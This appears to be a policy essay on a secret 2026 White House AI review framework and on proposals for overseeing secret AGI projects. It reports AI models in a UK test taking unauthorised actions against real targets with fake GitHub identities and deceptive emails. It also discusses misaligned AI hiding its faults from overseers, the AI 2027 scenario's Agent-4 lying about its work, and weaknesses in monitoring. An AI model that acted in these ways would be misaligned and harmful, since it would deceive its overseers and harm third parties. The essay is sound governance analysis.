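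Some of the other grounds for withholding information fit the trusted partners' names better than the framework. The government said it had taken the names from confidential customer lists, which companies could reasonably expect it to protect, whereas the framework is a government document. The privilege for deliberation protects discussions leading up to a decision, and the White House had already called the framework complete, although the exemption that includes this privilege also covers presidential communications.

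The government also said that it could not separate out any part of the seven pages describing the voluntary programme for safe release, even though the published order already explains the programme's purpose and main steps. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in the documents it reviewed. The leaks probably don't help Protect Democracy, because courts distinguish a leak from an official acknowledgement.

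### The government's case for secrecy

The White House did not explain its decision when Semafor asked about it for *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. But the White House's October letter, the order and officials' other statements suggest a fairly strong case for it.

Hackers could use a list of trusted partners to identify which organisations had an unreleased model with advanced cyber abilities. The model might be easier to steal from a small utility than from its developer. The Congressional Research Service warned of a similar danger in federal systems, where sensitive details about several companies' models could attract attackers.

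Secrecy may also encourage companies to cooperate. The government wants an "early look" at powerful models, as the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts it, and companies are more likely to agree if they trust the government with their designs and customer lists. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses protecting American intellectual property from adversaries. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference that industry had been "very sensitive" to the security concerns, according to CyberScoop (2026).

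He also warned that prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours (CIO Dive, 2026). Officials who expect frequent revisions to a framework may not want the public to treat an early version as settled policy. Semafor's *Reed's view* gave a less flattering explanation, that the government had not yet worked out much worth hiding. The framework's length and undefined terms give some support to this explanation.

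Finally, the framework is not formally binding. An AI company can read its terms and decline them, whereas the surveillance court's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act affected people who had no say in it.

The first two are good reasons to protect the partners' names and the companies' technical information, but they have little to do with how the government defines a covered model or who takes part in a review. Publishing the rules would still leave room for flexibility, because an agency can issue a dated rule and replace it the following week. The administration also took two months to write this framework, so it was not revising policy every 48 hours.

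### Objections to rules that only some companies have read

In September, more than two dozen organisations wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, which seldom agree about regulation.

Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the two groups that led the letter. In the group's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, he compared AI companies to banks, arguing that outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation and customers need to know that a bank has to meet strong standards.

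Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, made a similar argument for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation. He thought the main purpose of testing models was to give people a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If the government hides its criteria and results, nobody can tell whether the evaluators are competent. People may suspect favouritism when a model passes and political punishment when one fails.

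The public can learn very little from a model's release under these rules. Officials may have reviewed the model and found no problem, or found one that the developer fixed. The developer may have released it despite their objections, or never submitted it, or the model may have fallen below the threshold for review. Outsiders will be too confident if they mistake release for approval, and may be too suspicious if they assume a political deal.

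Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that frameworks like this one would entrench the largest companies, because customers might come to see their closed models as government-approved. Open-model companies were unsure whether they could submit a model at all. Semafor also reported concern in the industry that companies that hadn't been briefed might not volunteer for reviews because they knew too little about them. That would defeat part of the government's purpose.

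Many smaller companies probably lose little for now, since the framework appears to cover only the most advanced models. Early access for trusted partners is a more immediate problem. A security company that gets a new model weeks before its competitors can find more flaws and sell better protection. Independent programmers who maintain widely used software could also benefit from early access, but Protect Democracy could find no way for them to apply. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds that the administration has a history of making companies compete for favourable treatment.

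The critics also doubted that the government had the legal authority for the review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". No law specifically sets up the review, and the order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. The lack of a specific law matters much more if companies cooperate because they fear another directive like the one Anthropic received than if participation is really voluntary, since the government does not usually need a special law to test a product at a company's invitation.

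Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the combination of "secret, voluntary rules". If the rules were public, customers and reporters could notice when companies ignored them, and if they carried penalties, officials would have some power to enforce them. Without publicity or penalties, compliance depends on private dealings between the companies and the White House. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on the subject, wants to move the review to a civilian agency, where outsiders could question it.

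### Test questions and rules

Most of the critics did not ask the government to publish everything. Londoño accepted that the government should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and Protect Democracy left the classified benchmarks out of its request.

Suppose the NSA tests models on 20 simulated computer networks, and a model is covered if it can break into 12 of them without human help. The NSA would have good reasons to keep the networks secret. If it published them, developers could train their models on the networks, and the scores would mean much less. Attackers might also learn which defences the agency thought were weak.

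Whether to publish the pass mark of 12 is harder to decide. If it were public, a developer could train its model to score no higher than 11, and a foreign government could learn what level of skill worries American officials. But the order lets officials share their assessments with developers, so hiding the number from the public would do little to prevent cheating. The NSA could publish a rough description of the threshold, such as the ability to break into a typical company network unaided, and keep the exact score secret.

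The rest of the framework mostly covers procedure, including how a developer asks for a review, how long the review takes, who can see the model, and what security the government promises. As with the law on wiretaps, a spy would learn little from it. Officials could black out any exceptions, such as the location of a secure computer.

In the October letter, the government gave the same national security reason for withholding the framework as for withholding the partners' names, which are much more sensitive. Even for the partners, it could have disclosed the selection criteria and the number of organisations in each industry without naming anyone.

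### What government testers tell the public

The United States already had a civilian body for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the Biden administration's US AI Safety Institute. NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

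CAISI had published some of its work, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that found shortcomings and risks. Miller (2026) reports in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that Cairncross told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security. The tests could continue without public reports, and officials could still act on the results in private.

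National security could justify removing a working attack method from a report. It is a weaker reason for withholding every report, because some findings, such as how one model compares with another, can be useful without helping an attacker. In a letter from the same month, US Senator Budd argued that more high-quality research by CAISI would help developers of both models and benchmarks (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

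The earlier agreements did not provide for transparency about testing either, and they did not include every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI had therefore been publishing its reports voluntarily, and apparently one official could end the practice with an instruction.

The unpublished framework also matters to foreign governments. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would stop American companies from sharing models with them. Such a restriction would matter greatly to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models itself.

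The institute has published at least one alarming result. In August it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. According to Nolan, the institute attributed 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

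The institute also disclosed that it had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, and that it still did not fully understand why they had moved from the test environment to real targets. It could report this without publishing its test questions, and it put the 19 actions in proportion by explaining that they came from a few connected behaviours. GitHub confirmed that the activity had broken its terms of service, so readers did not have to rely on the institute's word alone.

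## Proposals for overseeing an AI project that is itself secret

The US review of frontier models takes place shortly before release. A company could avoid it by keeping its best model for internal use, such as speeding up its research, and outsiders might not know there was anything to oversee. Several proposals deal with this case.

### Why a few dozen people might judge the safety of AGI

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the first company to build AGI would probably hide it. He thought there was a good chance somebody would train AGI before the end of the decade.

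Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this delay while they used the system to automate their research and build more powerful ones. He thought they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. He also expected the secret to be easier to keep than Google's work on military drones or on a censored search engine for China, because AGI could replace many of the employees who might leak it. He accepted that he could be wrong if training AGI required something hard to hide, such as learning from millions of conversations with customers.

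He also expected the company's leaders to tell the White House about the project, even if they had bad intentions. A president who learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had known from the start and agreed to help keep it from China would be more likely to call the whistleblower a traitor.

On this account, a few dozen people inside the company would have to work out whether the AI was safe. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. This group would bring in few outside experts, because any of them could leak information. It might have to decide whether to retrain a model so that people could follow its reasoning, even though retraining would be slow and expensive, would make the model less capable and might not work. It would also have to decide which side the AI should take if the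 company and the government came into conflict.

Engineers can fix some alignment failures when they find them, as they do with ordinary software faults. Other failures would lead the AI to hide the problem, and Kokotajlo thinks a single one of these could be catastrophic in a system more capable than the people checking it. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman AI that the small group believes is safe. His rough probabilities for several kinds of misalignment are hard to use because they add up to 95% and refer to categories that are not on his list.

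If the group did get alignment right, it would control an extraordinarily powerful AI that few others knew about. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to misuse it, perhaps just to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

So far companies have been less secretive than Kokotajlo feared. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR assess their most capable internal models. But Kokotajlo's prediction was about AGI, and the reasons he gives for secrecy would become stronger as companies got closer to it.

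### What Kokotajlo would publish

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would make the race closer and reward whoever cut corners. He changed his mind partly because he came to think the race was happening anyway. He had also pictured openness as a scale from total secrecy to free access to a model's weights, and had overlooked the options in between. Finally, he had assumed that the way to keep AGI from bad people was for good people to build it first, but he no longer trusted anyone with that much power.

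He would still keep the weights secret. He wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, and companies or governments to back the promise with reporting rules such as these:

- Once its AI passes a set score on certain tests, a company publishes its best internal results on every capability that matters.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers can use every model the company is using internally, under heavy monitoring, to look for faults and study alignment.
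- The company publishes a safety case, a document arguing that it is not endangering the public, and keeps it up to date. Employees can criticise it in public without asking permission.

Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to work on checking the safety case and studying the models. David Rein's experience gives the idea some support. Charnock and colleagues report that Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. However, he was one person with unusually good access, so his success may be better evidence for giving researchers access than for adding more of them.

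Kokotajlo wants the public to be able to observe and criticise the people in charge, but none of his proposed rules would make a company name them, report their votes or publish their reasons. The public would be better informed, but the same small group would still make the decisions. He is less confident in these policies than in his account of the danger.

### The Oversight Committee in AI 2027

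AI 2027, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, had already described such a project at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2027, OpenBrain uses its best models for its own research. It has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but the agreement defines deployment as release outside the company, so the institute knows nothing about the best models while they are used only internally. OpenBrain also sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, in case they reveal what it is doing.

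In the scenario *AI 2027*, researchers at the company OpenBrain find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. They write a memo asking the company to stop using the model, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In October 2027 someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees.

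The White House makes the committee's existence public, announcing that the company was out of control and that the government has now established oversight, but the public learns much less about how the committee works. In one of the scenario's two endings, it grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, one of them the president. When voters ask in 2028 who controls the AIs, the vice president describes the committee vaguely as a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent demands more information, but most voters are satisfied.

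AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain tells the public that it is adding safeguards, but these are quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. The worried researchers have nobody else to appeal to, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who help catch Agent-4 lying about its work.

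At first, secrecy keeps the memo from Congress and the public, who force the government to act as soon as they hear of it. After the vote to continue, secrecy hides the committee's actual reasons, which might have contradicted the official story.

In the slower ending, secrecy also protects the committee's power. Every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AI, so nobody can easily plot against the rest. Sharing the logs doesn't protect the public if the members agree among themselves. The members give both parties equal access to the AI during the election, partly because one member might otherwise tell Congress. The ending leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power or uses the AI to keep it.

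The scenario is a thought experiment. Its writers chose how the committee voted, and since Kokotajlo, one of them, also wrote the essay, the scenario does not independently support his argument. They call it a forecast, not a recommendation, and invite critics to write their own versions. It is useful here mainly because it shows how a government could truthfully announce that oversight existed while telling voters almost nothing about it.

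### Four other designs

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what should happen if the US government took over AGI development, without saying whether it should. It proposes that Congress create a board of civilian technical experts. Unlike the wartime Interim Committee, which could only advise, the board would have the legal power to forbid a large training run or the use of a new model inside the project.

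The board would vote before training began, after the main stage of training, before anyone used the model internally and whenever the project wanted to give it more access. Each time, the engineers would have to present a safety case and win a supermajority. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but would need approval from increasingly senior people to keep it halted. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board as far as possible to technical safety, leaving strategy and diplomacy to others, to limit its power.

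*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) advises AI companies to set up an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and a separate technical team to supervise how they use their own most advanced systems. Before using such a system, a company would describe it to selected recipients, including cleared employees and relevant government agencies. In return, governments might offer help with energy supplies or security.

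Charnock and colleagues focus on what companies should report. They list questions about a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and about the company's governance. A company would answer them every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly, giving the public a summary and regulators and outside evaluators more detail.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom instead suggests that one or more publicly traded companies should develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide, including rivals of the United States, should buy shares. Rivals that own shares in a company might feel less need to race against it. Because new regulations take a long time to write, he thinks the government might also need a task force that meets regularly with the company, officials working inside it, or a board that monitors it continuously.

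| Design | Who oversees the project | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's reporting rules | The public and outside researchers, who can criticise but not decide | Everyone sees the best scores and the safety case, and 10,000 researchers can use the models |
| Board created by Congress | Civilian experts who can forbid a training run | An inspector general's redacted reports are public, but the plan for the board does not say what the board itself would publish |
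| Company board for internal use | The board and a technical team | Cleared staff and government agencies see capabilities, test results and safety measures |
| Regular reports on internal use | Regulators and outside evaluators | The public sees summaries, and the overseers see details |
| Publicly traded AGI company | Directors, shareholders and perhaps a government body | Shareholders see what the law requires, but Bostrom's main text does not say what a government body would publish |

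The congressional board would be fairly public by default. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members must be confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. A board set up the same way would have a published mandate and known members unless Congress deliberately hid them.

Knowing the members' names would be especially useful because it is hard to say who counts as an expert on AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. But the public might not see how the members voted, or why.

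Bostrom's company would have to disclose to investors who controlled it, as Anthropic did in its October 2026 filing. But the rules for such filings exist to protect investors, and would not obviously require a government task force to explain why it had allowed a dangerous project to continue.

Charnock and colleagues list more specific governance questions. A company would say which uses of its models it forbids, roughly how many employees have access, how staff can report incidents, which worrying behaviours it looks for and how it plans to respond. No question covers who approves a new internal use or whether anybody objected, so a company could answer them all without revealing whether it had an independent overseer.

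### Telling only selected recipients

Disclosure to selected recipients is an attractive compromise because it can inform someone with the power to act without informing rivals. Its value depends heavily on who the recipients are. In Kokotajlo's argument, the president is told from the beginning, which makes the project harder to stop because the president then has a stake in keeping it quiet. Telling one more person with the same interests would add little.

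A better list would include people and organizations with a reason to object, such as opposition leaders in Congress or an allied country's testing institute. The wording also has to cover internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. Careful drafting could therefore prevent mistakes like Britain's exclusion in AI 2027.

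Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep embarrassing findings confidential so that companies will be more open with them. This agreement may get reviewers better information, but it protects companies from criticism as well as from spies. It also leaves reviewers with little they can do if a company ignores their findings.

### What California and the European Union already require

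SB 53, a 2025 California law, already requires some disclosure about internal use. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework on their websites. According to Charnock and colleagues, the framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

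Developers send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for published frameworks and confidential quarterly summaries.

Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories' reports on each model must describe how they have used it and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues say the code's eighth commitment requires information about internal governance. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

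These duties would apply to a model that a company had never announced, unlike OpenBrain's agreement with the British. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what information about internal deployments companies should disclose or make public. None of the provisions they quote would require a company to name the people who approve internal use or report how often those people refuse it.

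SB 53 does not directly require outside evaluation either, so a company could publish a careful procedure and ignore it. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use a published framework against them. This argument is more persuasive when someone is likely to discover the deception. The law also probably would not bind an AGI project run by the federal government, which is the kind of project Hastings-Woodhouse designed the congressional board to oversee.

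### Whether disclosure would help rivals

The main objection to this openness is that it would speed up rivals. They learn what is possible from a published score, which may also help them raise money to match it. If thousands of researchers had access to a model, its answers could leak, and competitors could train on them.

In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo replies that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what the leader publishes. He expects the Chinese government to learn about an American project by spying and hacking, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He also argues that a safety case does little to help anyone build AI faster, and warns that companies and the White House will tend to exaggerate the harm from disclosure.

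This answer works better for China than for other American companies, which probably cannot spy on each other as well as a government can. A hint that one training method works could save a competitor months. But people in the industry may already hear much about what their competitors have, whereas legislators can dismiss the same rumours as hype. Slowing rivals down also makes the world safer only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. The main question is how much a rival would gain from Kokotajlo's disclosures, and he does not estimate this.

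The objection applies much less to facts about the overseer. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors might race harder if they saw a company shift its computing power towards internal research. Their worries about disclosing governance practices are that it might embarrass a company, discourage it from examining those practices too closely, or let it excuse them by pointing to a competitor with worse ones. None of these would help a rival build a better model. A list of the employees with access to a model could help a spy, but the public does not need that list.

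Timing is an exception, because if the congressional board announced each vote on the day it was held, rivals could follow the project's progress from one stage of training to the next. A delay of several months would deny them most of this information and still let outsiders judge the board's record. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar delay for disclosing details of how a company's internal models relate to its public ones.

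The other exception is the existence of an oversight body created for a single secret project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that a US national AI project would probably alarm other countries and might lead China to race harder or threaten sabotage. Announcing the project's oversight body could have the same effect.

But hiding the board might not keep the project hidden. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could watch data centres and check whether leading AI researchers had stopped publishing, as Flyorov noticed American physicists had. Congress could also create the board before any project began, so that the board's existence would reveal nothing about the project's timing.

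### Checks that complete secrecy would prevent

Some kinds of oversight are impossible if nobody outside a project knows it exists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods governments could use to check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research. One is to test a developer's models for improvements that permitted work could not explain. Scher notes that this "cannot function when development is entirely secret", because the testers need the model. It could still work if the developer gave them early access.

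Scher reached this conclusion by reasoning about what the test requires, not by experiment, and the conclusion applies just as well to a single company. METR can review a model that is secret from the public, but only if METR knows the model exists. A secret project can therefore have competent outside reviewers, provided that someone ensures they know about every model.

Finding a project that hides from everyone is much harder. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight advanced AI chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips and is easier to detect, but he still considers unknown data centres the most difficult problem, especially once AI can do the research without human experts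 who might reveal the project.

Until then, he thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective ways to discover a covert project. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expects whistleblower protections to reveal more than companies disclose themselves. This is a practical reason to publish an oversight body's existence and rules. An employee may not recognise a breach of rules they have never seen, and cannot report one to a committee they have never heard of; OpenBrain's whistleblower had to go to a newspaper.

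Existing legal protection for whistleblowers may also be too narrow. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that US law protects employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is or when it might happen. One proposal would instead protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. An engineer inside the project could also raise a technical objection anonymously through a representative, and appeal if the reviewers rejected it.

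Scher would also pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests that at least five employees from different parts of a company should regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. This would cost very little, though he concedes that it would not stop a highly competent adversary.
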